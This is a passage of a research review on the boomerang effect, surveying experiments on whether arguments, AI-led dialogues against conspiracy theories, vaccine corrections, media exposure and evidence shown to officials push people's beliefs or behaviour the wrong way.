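A hidden minority should be easiest to find among people who face arguments against something that matters to them personally. Most experiments choose the topic for everyone, so they include many participants who don't much care about it. In *Confronting Core Issues* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024), Velez and Liu instead asked Americans to name a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments tailored to each answer. Participants held these positions strongly, with an average certainty of 97 out of 100 in the first experiment.

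In the first two experiments, participants read short arguments for their position, against it, or a mixture, and wrote down their thoughts. About 25% of their thoughts about opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with 9% for supportive arguments. This is the resistance that Lodge and Taber described, but it did not strengthen participants' positions on average. Where attitudes changed detectably, people who had read opposing arguments were slightly less certain than those who had read only supportive ones.

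In the third experiment, some people read a passionate but civil paragraph against their own view, and others read an unrelated text. The first group's agreement with their own position fell by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It fell most among people who knew a lot about politics, who should resist best according to the theory of entrenchment.

Velez and Liu then made the arguments hostile. A participant who wanted free public college read, "It is absolutely absurd to suggest that public universities should be tuition free," followed by a demand to stop expecting handouts. Because most people were already at the top of the usual scales, the researchers also built two new measures. One recorded how willing people were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview, and the other how far they would accept costs to support it, which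 they called extremity. The table gives the effects in scale points, compared with people who read an unrelated text:

| Experiment | Tone of the argument | Willingness to defend the position | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2,017 people) | Hostile | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Fifth (1,922 people) | Hostile | −0.02 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| Fifth | Civil | −0.22 | +0.09 (not significant) |

The hostile arguments produced a boomerang effect on average, against a control group and in two experiments, so at least some participants must have moved away from the argument. This is among the best evidence for boomerangs in any study of strong attitudes. But only the effect on attitude extremity appeared in both experiments. The fifth experiment also doesn't clearly show a difference between the hostile and civil arguments on that measure, since the gap between +0.20 and +0.09 is small compared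 with the uncertainty in each. Only the civil argument made people less willing to defend their position.

The new measures also leave some doubt about what changed, because someone who has just read an insult may be more eager to speak up for free college without being any surer that it is a good policy. The free-college paragraph contained insults and claims but no figures or studies, so the reversal is better evidence of how people react to insults than of how they react to contrary evidence. This agrees with the 2017 experiment by Kim, Levine and Allen, in which only the insulting message produced a boomerang.

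Velez and Liu acknowledge that some politically relevant subgroup might polarise even when the average person does not. In their third experiment, they checked for such subgroups by ideology, political knowledge, attentiveness and the quality of written answers. The civil argument weakened attitudes in every group.

### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

Believers in conspiracy theories are another group in which reversals seem likely, since many psychologists thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and so resisted evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Some then had a written conversation of about eight minutes with the language model GPT-4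 Turbo, which argued against the theory and responded to the evidence they had given. A randomly chosen control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters or whether cats are better than dogs.

In two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 and 12.3 points more than in the control group. In the first experiment, the effect was undiminished after two months. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4).

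Costello and colleagues also used a statistical method to search for groups that respond differently, based on characteristics such as age, trust in institutions and initial belief. Even the least responsive group lowered its belief by an estimated 6.6 points or so. This method searches more thoroughly for a hidden minority than splitting a sample by party does, but each estimate is still an average, and the method can find only groups defined by characteristics the questionnaire measured.

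In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. That September the researchers posted corrected data, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, whose summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20%, now based on 2,044 people instead of 2,190. The detailed figures above come from the original version and may change slightly. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the main finding in two independent experiments, so it does not depend on that dataset.

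The original team has also replicated the result. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory and by 1.4 points in the control group. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Reactance theory predicts that both would provoke resistance. Neither approach detectably weakened the effect, though the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about half. Only instructing the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument made a large difference, cutting the average fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8.

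In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a study of 955 people, conversations with a language model also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report that belief fell among 1,224 people who believed such theories. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran the conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, when few facts were available. Belief fell by only about 7 points compared with the control group, with no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

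### How many believers became surer?

None of these averages gives the number of people whose belief rose. *Just the Facts* comes closest. Among the people who explained their reaction after the conversations that used evidence, 584 had lowered their rating and 474 had kept it the same or raised it. Costello and colleagues don't report how many of the 474 raised it, so it could be many or hardly any.

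The bounds also apply to another of their results. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 3 of 197 in the control group (1.5%) ended below it, compared with 75 of 324 (23%) who discussed their theory. The conversation can therefore have kept at most about 1.5% of people on the believing side who would otherwise have left it. This limit is tight, but it covers only a narrow kind of reversal and doesn't include, for example, someone who went from 70 to 90.

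*Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) counts the people who became more certain of a theory after discussing it with a chatbot on a public website. Of the visitors, 61% became less certain, 23% gave the same rating and 17% became more certain. The 17% is a poor estimate of how often the conversation backfires, because there was no control group to show how many ratings would have risen anyway. The website also invited visitors to test their beliefs against a "debunking bot", which Dollman thinks encouraged trolling. Some visitors chose theories they did not believe, and a rating that started at zero could only stay there or go up.

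People who agree to take a half-hour paid survey may be more open to argument than the most committed believers. Participants in *Just the Facts* did not know beforehand that it was about conspiracy theories, and few dropped out when they found out, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

### Exposure to the other side's media

Outside the laboratory, people encounter opposing views over weeks, from sources they may dislike. The sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues studied this in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (2018). They surveyed Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and paid a random group of them to follow an automated account for a month. Each day the account reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side.

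Republicans who had been offered the liberal account ended the month with more conservative views on a set of policy questions than Republicans in the control group. The difference was about 0.1 standard deviations across everyone offered the account, and an estimated 0.6 among those who followed it most attentively. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the shift was not statistically significant.

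This is a genuine boomerang in attitude, measured against a control group in ordinary life. But the messages mixed arguments with group cues, and the experiment cannot show which moved Republicans. A feed full of the other party's leaders may also contain a lot of hostility toward one's own party, which would connect the result to Velez and Liu's hostile arguments.

Later field experiments on other media have not found the same reversal. In 2018 Andrew Guess and colleagues encouraged Americans to make either Fox News or the left-leaning HuffPost their browser's home page. This had little effect on their opinions, but both groups trusted the mainstream media less up to a year later. The economist Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to conservative or liberal news outlets. Seeing news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party but did not detectably change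 their political opinions.

Andreu Casas and colleagues tried to provoke a boomerang effect by paying liberals to read far-right sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read left-wing ones such as *Mother Jones*, but found little evidence of one. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues showed about 23,000 Facebook users less content from like-minded sources for three months around the 2020 American election. This did not measurably change the users' ideological extremity or their dislike of the other party.

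The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found people moving in the other direction. In September 2020 they paid about 300 regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month. Compared with other Fox viewers, the group learned facts that Fox had covered little and became more moderate on some issues. Most of these changes faded after the payments stopped and people went back to Fox.

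None of these experiments repeated the Twitter design, so Bail's result could still hold for Twitter in 2018. An average near zero, as in the Facebook experiment, could also result from opposite reactions cancelling out. But the later studies make it unlikely that exposure to opposing media generally drives people away, and the strongest evidence that some people move away involves messages that attacked them or came from their political opponents.

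## Do attitudes and behaviour reverse when beliefs do not?

The hostile arguments in Velez and Liu's experiments and the opposing Twitter accounts in Bail's study changed what people favoured or would defend, but not their factual beliefs. A correction might convince people that a claim is false but make them less willing to do what its sender wants, and researchers who measure only beliefs would count it as a success.

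### How someone can accept a fact and move away

Suppose a mother is deciding whether her next child should have the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. She gives protection 6 points in favour, fear of autism 3 points against, and fear of other side effects 1 point against (all invented figures), so her balance is 6 − 3 − 1 = +2. A leaflet then persuades her that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, which reduces that fear from 3 points to 1. But reading about vaccine safety also reminds her of a friend's baby who had a high fever after an injection, which raises her fear of other side effects from 1 point to 5. Her balance is now 6 − 1 − 5 = 0, so she is less willing to vaccinate than before, even though she believes the leaflet.

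An attitude reverses only if the new worry outweighs the one the leaflet removed. If her fear of side effects had grown only to 3 points, her balance would still be +2. We should therefore expect attitudes to stay the same more often than they reverse.

A message can shift attitudes or behaviour in the unintended direction even when readers accept its evidence, because they usually learn more from it than the one fact it corrects. A leaflet denying that a vaccine causes one illness may also list the side effects it does have, which can make readers less willing to be vaccinated. A household that learns its neighbours use more electricity also learns that using more is normal, and may then use more itself.

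### Corrections about vaccines

The best-known case is *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014), an experiment with 1,759 American parents. About 12 days before the experiment, the parents answered eight survey questions about vaccines, and the researchers used the answers to divide them into thirds. Some parents then read a text from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explaining the lack of evidence that the MMR vaccine causes autism, while a control group read about feeding birds.

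The correction reduced belief in the autism myth, including among the third with the least favourable attitudes. But in that third, the share who said they were very likely to give MMR to another child fell from 70% to 45%. The odds ratio was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.64. (Odds of 70 to 30 are 2.33, and 2.33 × 0.36 = 0.84, which is a probability of about 46%.)

Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?*, found the same pattern among 1,000 American adults. Some read a CDC text explaining that the flu vaccine cannot cause flu, and a control group read nothing. The table compares the correction group with the control group in both experiments:

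| Experiment and group | Accepted the myth, control → correction | Intended to vaccinate, control → correction |
|---|---|---|
| MMR, least favourable third | 8.9% → 5.1% (strongly agreed) | 70% → 45% (very likely) |
| Flu, very or extremely worried about side effects | 70% → 51% | 46% → 27% |
| Flu, everyone else | 39% → 27% | no significant change |

Nyhan and his colleagues infer that the reluctant participants defended their attitude by thinking of other concerns. They also cite a 1996 study in which parents who did not vaccinate saw the whooping cough vaccine as less dangerous after reading accurate information, yet felt less inclined to use it. But they did not ask participants in either of their own experiments what other concerns they had thought of.

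The flu text suggests a simpler explanation. It said that the injection can cause soreness and redness, and that the nasal spray contains weakened live viruses and can cause a runny nose, a cough, chills and headaches. Readers who were already worried about side effects could believe all of this and become less willing to get vaccinated. But these readers did not rate the vaccine as less safe overall, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

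The MMR result is the stronger of the two. The researchers measured attitudes beforehand and correctly predicted that the least favourable parents would become less willing to vaccinate, though they also predicted, wrongly, that these parents would believe the myth more. Three other messages, about the dangers of the diseases, left these parents' intentions close to the control group's, so an unusual control group probably doesn't explain the result. However, the study measured intention with a single question. The parents were also lukewarm about vaccines, not the committed opponents whom the theory of worldview backfire describes. Their attitudes averaged 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of those in the control group planned to vaccinate.

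The flu result is much less secure. The worried group had only 226 people, about 75 for each of the three versions of the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in intention barely excludes zero, and the interval for the drop in false belief barely includes it. When the researchers asked again after the November 2012 election, most of the difference in intention had disappeared. They place little weight on that second survey because many of the most worried people didn't return.

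Two of the MMR experiment's other messages increased false beliefs. Among the least favourable parents, a mother's account of her baby's measles raised the estimated share who thought serious side effects very likely from 7.7% to 13.8%. Photographs of sick children raised strong agreement that vaccines cause autism from 8.9% to 12.6%. The experiment tested four messages on three outcomes, and across all parents, three of the 12 comparisons showed a significant reversal. Chance would produce 0.3 on average, so it is unlikely to explain all three. But when Ecker and colleagues showed people photographs of sick children in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, false beliefs did not rise.

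### Do the drops in intention come back?

In *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), Kathryn Haglin repeated the flu experiment within a larger survey and did not find the backfire. *Why the 'Backfire Effect' on Flu Vaccines Might Not Hold*, a summary of the paper, reports as its main result that false beliefs did not rise. That does not by itself contradict the original experiment, in which false beliefs fell. But the 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues says Haglin used the same methods and questions as the original and counts the result as a failed replication, which suggests that intention to vaccinate did not drop either.

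In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017) tested an MMR correction on 585 parents, again with a text about feeding birds as the control. The correction eased parents' worries about serious side effects but did not weaken belief in a link between MMR and autism. Parents with favourable attitudes did not change their intentions. Some participants also reflected on their most important values, which should make people less defensive if they resist corrections to protect their identity. This exercise did not make parents with negative attitudes more willing to vaccinate, and may have made them less willing.

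Other messages have increased reluctant parents' intention to vaccinate their children. *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11* reports that parents who read a short message about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines had an average intention of 2.70 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 1.68 in the control group. A longer safety message and two messages about protection had no detectable effect. *Effect of information provision on parental intention toward COVID-19 vaccination for children* reports that information about the vaccine also raised parents' intentions in a national experiment in South Korea.

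The unpublished flu flyer study is also weak evidence of a drop. The statisticians Sainani and Nuzzo found a draft in which people who had read the myths and facts rated their likelihood of vaccination 3.2 out of 9, compared with 3.1 in the control group.

That leaves three prominent reversals in vaccine intention: the MMR correction, the flu correction and the booklet that Pluviano and colleagues tested in 2017. Haglin's experiment did not reproduce the flu result, and Ecker and colleagues did not reproduce the booklet result. The MMR result is still reasonable grounds for caution with parents who are lukewarm about vaccination, but it is not enough to show that correcting vaccine myths generally discourages vaccination.

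### Facts that leave political support where it was

Corrections about politicians more often change only the factual belief. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood tested fact-checks of Donald Trump in 2016 and found that they corrected beliefs even among Trump's supporters, but did not measurably change how people felt about Trump. Supporters could accept that a claim about crime was wrong and still prefer Trump for other reasons, as in the vaccine example, but here those reasons did not become stronger. Reversals in political attitudes have mostly come from messages with party labels, insults or, as in Hart and Nisbet's experiment, a story about distant victims.

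### What people do

In 2007 the psychologist Wesley Schultz and colleagues left cards at about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, showing each household its electricity use and the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less increased their use. The increase disappeared among low users whose cards also had a smiling face drawn on them.

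Some of the increase was probably regression to the mean. But the researchers randomly chose which households got a card with a face, so regression should have affected low users equally with either card. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a sign of approval keeps low users from drifting toward the average. The evidence that the plain card increased their use is weaker, because it depends on comparing households with their own earlier readings.

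The economist Hunt Allcott later evaluated similar letters in a programme covering about 600,000 American households. Compared with a randomly chosen control group, the heaviest tenth of users cut their consumption by 6.3% and the lightest tenth by 0.3%. The boomerang did not appear in this much larger test, but the letters also praised low users, and such praise had prevented the boomerang in San Marcos.

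Purchases also measure behaviour directly. Griffiths, Boivin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines*, recorded 10,734 sales from two machines in a British hospital over 90 days. Every six days, they randomly assigned each machine's healthier snacks no label, a "lighter choices" label, or the same label with the name and logo of the National Health Service. Neither label changed sales overall. But among people paying by card at the machine in the emergency department, sales of unhealthy snacks were higher when the healthier ones carried the health service's logo.

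Griffiths and colleagues suggest three explanations. Tired and worried people may have reacted against advice from the organisation that was keeping them waiting, in line with reactance theory. Seeing a healthy option may have satisfied their wish to be healthy without their having to buy it. Or the label may have made the healthier snacks seem less tasty.

Chance is a better explanation than any of these. The researchers divided the sales by machine and payment method and made three comparisons between labels in each of the four groups. Chance would produce an average of 0.6 significant results in 12 comparisons, and they found one (p = 0.043). None of the other explanations predicts that only people paying by card would react.

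### Climate messages and effort

The largest test of climate messages, published in 2024 by the psychologist Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, involved 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers tested how 11 short interventions, such as writing a letter to someone in a future generation, affected belief in climate change, support for policy, willingness to share climate information, and effort. To measure effort, they asked participants to search through pages of numbers and paid for trees to be planted in return for completed pages.

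The 11 interventions had small effects, largely limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change. At most, they raised belief by 2.3%, policy support by 2.6% and willingness to share information by 12.1%. None increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

The drop in tree planting is a boomerang in behaviour, measured against a control group in a very large sample. Participants may have planted fewer trees because they were tired after an exercise that took longer than the control group's task, or because they felt they had already done something for the climate, rather than because they rejected the message. A message's effect on what people say about a problem may therefore be a poor guide to how much work they will do on it.

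One of the 11 interventions presented climate action as a way to preserve the participant's way of life. According to *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, it raised belief by 0.85% and policy support by 0.74%, but had no overall effect on tree planting. When other researchers separated the participants by politics, they found that it raised belief among both liberals and conservatives, but raised policy support only among liberals and reduced tree planting among conservatives. This fits a reversal in behaviour without a reversal in belief, although it comes from a subgroup analysis of one intervention among 11.

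The idea behind that message came from a 2010 experiment with only 41 students at New York University. The experiment tested a message that called protecting nature patriotic and a way to preserve American life. It was meant to win over people who see the existing social order as fair and worth defending, and the results appeared to confirm that it did.

Inkuk Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 567 American adults. The effect on intentions disappeared, but the effect on signing environmental petitions partly replicated. Among people who strongly defended the social order, about 49% signed most of the petitions after reading the patriotic message, compared with 34% after the original control text. Among critics of the social order, the message seemed to backfire: 47% signed most of the petitions, compared with 61% after the control text. In further checks, however, the difference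 among critics was not significant, and the difference among defenders was significant only at the far end of the scale.

Kim and colleagues also added a group that read nothing, which the 2010 experiment had lacked. In that group, critics of the social order intended to do more for the environment than its defenders did. The other two groups read either an appeal to patriotism or a control text. Both texts stressed how much people depend on their country, so both may have dampened the critics' enthusiasm.

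Reversals are therefore less rare in behaviour than in factual belief, but few have been replicated. The drop in tree planting has the best evidence because the study was large, and the drop appeared for several of the interventions. An increase in electricity use is plausible when people learn only the average use, but it is easy to prevent.

### Doubt about things that are true

A message can also have its intended effect on how people judge a false claim while worsening their judgement of true ones. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested this among nearly 20,000 people aged 45 or older. Some watched a 20- or 50-second video explaining a manipulation tactic, such as scapegoating, while a control group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. Participants then judged manipulative statements and neutral ones, such as the claim that about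 5.8% of Americans suffer from shopping addiction.

For each statement, participants chose which tactic it used or answered "none of the above". The videos made them better at naming the tactic in manipulative statements. But after each of the six videos, they were less likely to correctly choose "none of the above" for neutral statements, by 0.09 to 0.24 standard deviations. For the longer scapegoating video, the drop was roughly 8 percentage points.

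This does not show that the viewers had become cynical, because their ratings of how manipulative the neutral statements were did not change, and they became slightly more willing to share them. The researchers suggest that the wrong answer options, some of which were tactics the videos had not explained, confused people. Viewers who have just learned the name of a tactic may also be quick to apply that name. In an earlier set of similar videos, only the one about personal attacks had this side effect.

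The longer scapegoating video had a boomerang effect in the strict sense, making people more willing to share manipulative scapegoating posts by 0.07 standard deviations. It increased their willingness to share neutral posts by more (0.12), and the shorter version had no significant effect on manipulative posts. The longer version was the only one of the six videos that significantly increased willingness to share manipulative posts.

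Evidence of wider suspicion comes from other kinds of intervention. *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review, describes research in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation made people more sceptical of both true and false information. It also cites two reviews that found no risk of backfire. Both findings can be right, since a warning can reduce belief in false claims, as intended, and also reduce belief in true ones.

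Whether such a warning does more harm than good depends on how much of what people usually read is false. Suppose it lowers belief in each false story by 10 points and in each true story by 2. If 5 of the 100 stories someone reads are false, the warning lowers belief in false stories by a total of 5 × 10 = 50 points and in true stories by 95 × 2 = 190. If half are false, the totals are 500 and 100. This may explain why, as the review also reports, interventions can do more harm than good among people who have not seen the misinformation.

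## How officials and professionals respond to contrary evidence

Most experiments on the boomerang effect have recruited students or members of the public, whose opinions rarely decide policy. Suppose a city councillor has campaigned for private companies to run the city's care homes, and then receives figures showing that residents are happier in the municipal ones. She has good reasons to take the figures seriously, because a wrong decision would harm residents, voters might blame her for it, and she reads such figures all the time. But she has also spent years defending private care, knows more objections than an ordinary voter does, and may look weak or lose her party's support if she changes sides.

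### Danish councillors and performance figures

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) tested whether politicians read unwelcome figures correctly. In November 2014 they invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Councillors first said whether they preferred public or private delivery of public services. Later they saw invented figures on two schools, or two road maintenance suppliers, and had to say which performed better.

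The figures were counts of people, so councillors had to work out the rates themselves. For example, a school with 225 satisfied parents out of 300 may look better than one with 168 out of 200, but its satisfaction rate is lower, at 75% compared with 84%. When the labels were "A" and "B", about three quarters of councillors answered correctly, whatever their politics. When the labels were "public" and "private", 84% to 98% of the councillors whose attitudes best fitted the figures answered correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those whose attitudes fitted worst. Each councillor saw randomly assigned labels, so differences in skill with numbers cannot explain the gap. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a bias of similar size.

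A third experiment, on rehabilitation after surgery, tested whether more evidence would overcome the bias, as Redlawsk's work on anxiety suggests it would. Councillors saw one, three or five sets of figures, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one set to 50 with five. The gap also grew when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant.

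These results show biased reading rather than a boomerang. The gap grew mostly because councillors who liked the answer did better with more figures, with their share of correct answers rising from about 77% to 92%. Those who disliked it did slightly worse, but the fall was within the margin of error. The researchers did not ask afterwards whether anyone's preference for public or private services had changed. *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, a popular summary by two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, adds in its headline that politicians "double down" when they get more evidence, which goes further than the experiment did. In the article itself, Dahlmann and Petersen say they expect evidence to change politicians' attitudes eventually.

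### Asking politicians to justify their answers

People often reason more carefully when they have to explain themselves, so Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, tested whether this would reduce the bias. They gave 889 Danish councillors and 2,109 members of the public a similar task about care for the elderly. Some participants also learned that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. The table gives the estimated share who read the figures correctly:

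| Group | Figures most unwelcome | Figures most welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify their answers made councillors more biased and probably made the public less biased, although the effect on the public narrowly missed statistical significance. In a separate experiment with 718 councillors, those who had to justify their answers spent 21% longer looking at the information. Christensen and Moynihan think they used the extra effort to build a case.

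This is a boomerang in the strict sense, since asking for a justification was meant to reduce bias but increased it compared with a control group. However, the experiment did not test whether the figures themselves moved anyone's attitude the wrong way.

The effect appeared only among councillors who had been in office for at least five years. They tended to cite the satisfaction figures when the figures suited them, and otherwise raised other considerations, such as fairness or staff training. This fits the idea that politicians learn on the job to defend a position. However, Christensen and Moynihan compared councillors by experience only after seeing the main result. They also surveyed the same population in the same weeks as Baekgaard and colleagues, so the two papers probably draw on a single survey and should not count as independent evidence that politicians read figures with bias.

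### How officials weigh research findings

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured whether new evidence changed people's beliefs, not just whether they could choose the right answer from a table. The 400 participants were policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment from 90%. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, which also showed how certain they were. They then saw two invented study results and answered again.

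Bayes' rule determines how much weight the new result should get:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = old variance / (old variance + study variance)

Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study finds 5 points. If the study is equally precise, its weight k is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's standard error is 2, k is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the new estimate should be 3.4. An official who ignores the study's precision would revise the estimate by the same amount in both cases.

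Vivalt and Coville found that participants gave more weight to results above their expectations than to results below them, and reacted too little to differences in precision. They calculate that after six typical studies, someone with these biases would expect a gain of 4.5 points, where an ideal reasoner would expect 4.1, and would be too sure of that estimate. Participants were slow to update on bad news, but on average they still moved toward the evidence.

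In this formula, an individual boomerang would give a k below 0. Only 55% of the estimates of k lay between 0 and 1, so many people either moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Vivalt and Coville suggest that some of this is noise from the sliders people used to record their beliefs. No group answered twice without seeing new results, so it is unclear how many of these movements would have happened anyway.

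About 39% of the participants were researchers, so this is the best evidence here on how scientists respond. Researchers began with lower and less certain expectations than policymakers. Their tendency to favour good news was too small to distinguish from zero, but it was also not significantly smaller than the policymakers'.

The evidence also influenced how participants allocated real money. Vivalt and Coville promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's allocation between cash payments, school meals and further research. People who saw larger estimated effects for cash payments allocated 7.1 percentage points more of the money to cash payments, and people who saw wider confidence intervals allocated 8.4 points less.

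### Experts' conclusions on divisive policies

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested issues on which American parties disagree. The participants were 690 state and local policymakers, including elected officials and legislative staff. A randomly chosen group read that university experts had concluded that giving drug users clean needles does not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe, or that rent control does not increase the supply of affordable housing. The table shows how far the message moved policy preferences toward the experts' conclusion, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

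| Issue | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | +4 | +2 |
| Genetically modified food | +8 | +9 |
| Rent control | +6 | +11 |

All six shifts were toward the evidence, as in ordinary persuasion. The estimates for needle exchanges are too imprecise to rule out a small reversal among Republicans, who were already much less favourable to the policy. Lee also estimated how many people took the experts' side. On rent control, the share who opposed it rose from about 13% to 18% among Democrats, who tended to favour it, and from about 49% to 70% among Republicans. Officials of both parties moved in the same direction, but the evidence won over far fewer Democrats, for whom it was unwelcome. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's analysis and got almost the same results, which confirms the calculations but does not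 test the findings on new officials.

The quality of the evidence may matter more to officials than their ideology does. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a 2025 experiment in which the communication researcher Daniel Bergan and colleagues showed 232 elected local officials strong or weak evidence for policies such as cash assistance and "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a 7-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, barely changed it. The officials did not show the boomerang that Zhao's weak arguments had produced among members of the public.

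### What mayors and councils did

In the first of two field experiments in *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) showed Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, the results of studies of early childhood programmes. On average, the 764 participants shifted their beliefs toward the findings, and they shifted further when the study was large. About a quarter did not change their beliefs, but there was little sign that officials favoured findings that confirmed their views.

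The researchers then randomly invited some of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from about 32%. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invited and uninvited groups differed by about 4 points, which is near the smallest difference that groups of about 900 can detect. The mayors may also have responded partly to the reminder that tax collection matters. Still, the session moved mayors toward the evidence, and the effect lasted long enough to change what their governments did.

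*Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption* (García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which local governments in Spain were sent research showing that a better Wikipedia page attracts tourists. The researchers randomly assigned 5,678 municipalities to hear this from a think tank or newspaper on their own side of politics, from one on the opposite side, from a research institution with no obvious politics, or not at all. A message from their own side raised the rate at which municipalities improved their pages by more than 65% compared with the control group. The same message from the other side had almost no effect.

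Councils ignored evidence from political opponents, but it did not push them in the opposite direction. Officials were equally likely to open the information whoever had sent it, so avoidance does not explain the result. In a follow-up survey of 1,600 policymakers, participants learned that a policy that sounded beneficial did harm. They changed their beliefs much less when the information came from a think tank on the opposing political side.

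### Bad news about their own programmes

In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) tested how officials respond to evidence they have reason to dislike. Many American states offer small payments to parents who open a college savings account. In a trial with 734,070 people in Illinois, the payments did not increase sign-ups. The researchers asked state officials who run such savings programmes to predict the result, then told a random group of them what it was.

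The officials had been too optimistic, and those who learned the result lowered their estimates and became less keen to expand the payments. They also became less interested in running policy experiments of any kind. After the same news, public support for experiments stayed high, though people trusted the government agencies involved less. The officials' loss of interest is an unwanted side effect and not quite a boomerang, because Briscese and List were reporting a result, not promoting experiments.

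### How far findings carry over from the public

Officials, like other people, move toward the evidence on average, and their biases are of similar size. Vivalt and Coville found the same tendencies among online workers, and Baekgaard and colleagues found no significant difference between politicians and citizens. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found that American officials had more accurate factual beliefs than the public but were just as divided by party.

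Requiring people to justify their judgments reduced bias among the public but increased it among politicians, so a remedy tested only on the public may not suit officials. Other professions may respond differently from politicians. Christensen and Moynihan cite research by Kahan and colleagues in which judges and lawyers showed less political bias than the public when they assessed legal questions. Unlike politicians, who represent one side, judges are expected to set politics aside. Aid officials in another study they cite became less biased after discussing evidence with colleagues. None of the experiments on officials recruited doctors or nurses, so their results are a weak guide to how clinicians respond to evidence against a treatment they use.

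Officials also judge whether a study applies to their own setting. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials preferred large studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to weaker kinds of study. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) found that policymakers would accept a 5.4-point smaller gain in enrolment from a programme if a local expert recommended it. An official who rejects a foreign trial may be resisting an unwelcome result or doubting that it would hold at home, so researchers need to ask about both.

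The officials who took part were also volunteers, and some were attending workshops on evaluating policy, so they may be more open to evidence than their colleagues. Most gave their answers privately. The mayors and councils who acted on evidence did so on cheap policies that few voters would dispute. None of these experiments confronted politicians in public with evidence against a policy they had campaigned for, the situation in which there is most reason to expect entrenchment.

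## How to design an information experiment that can detect a boomerang

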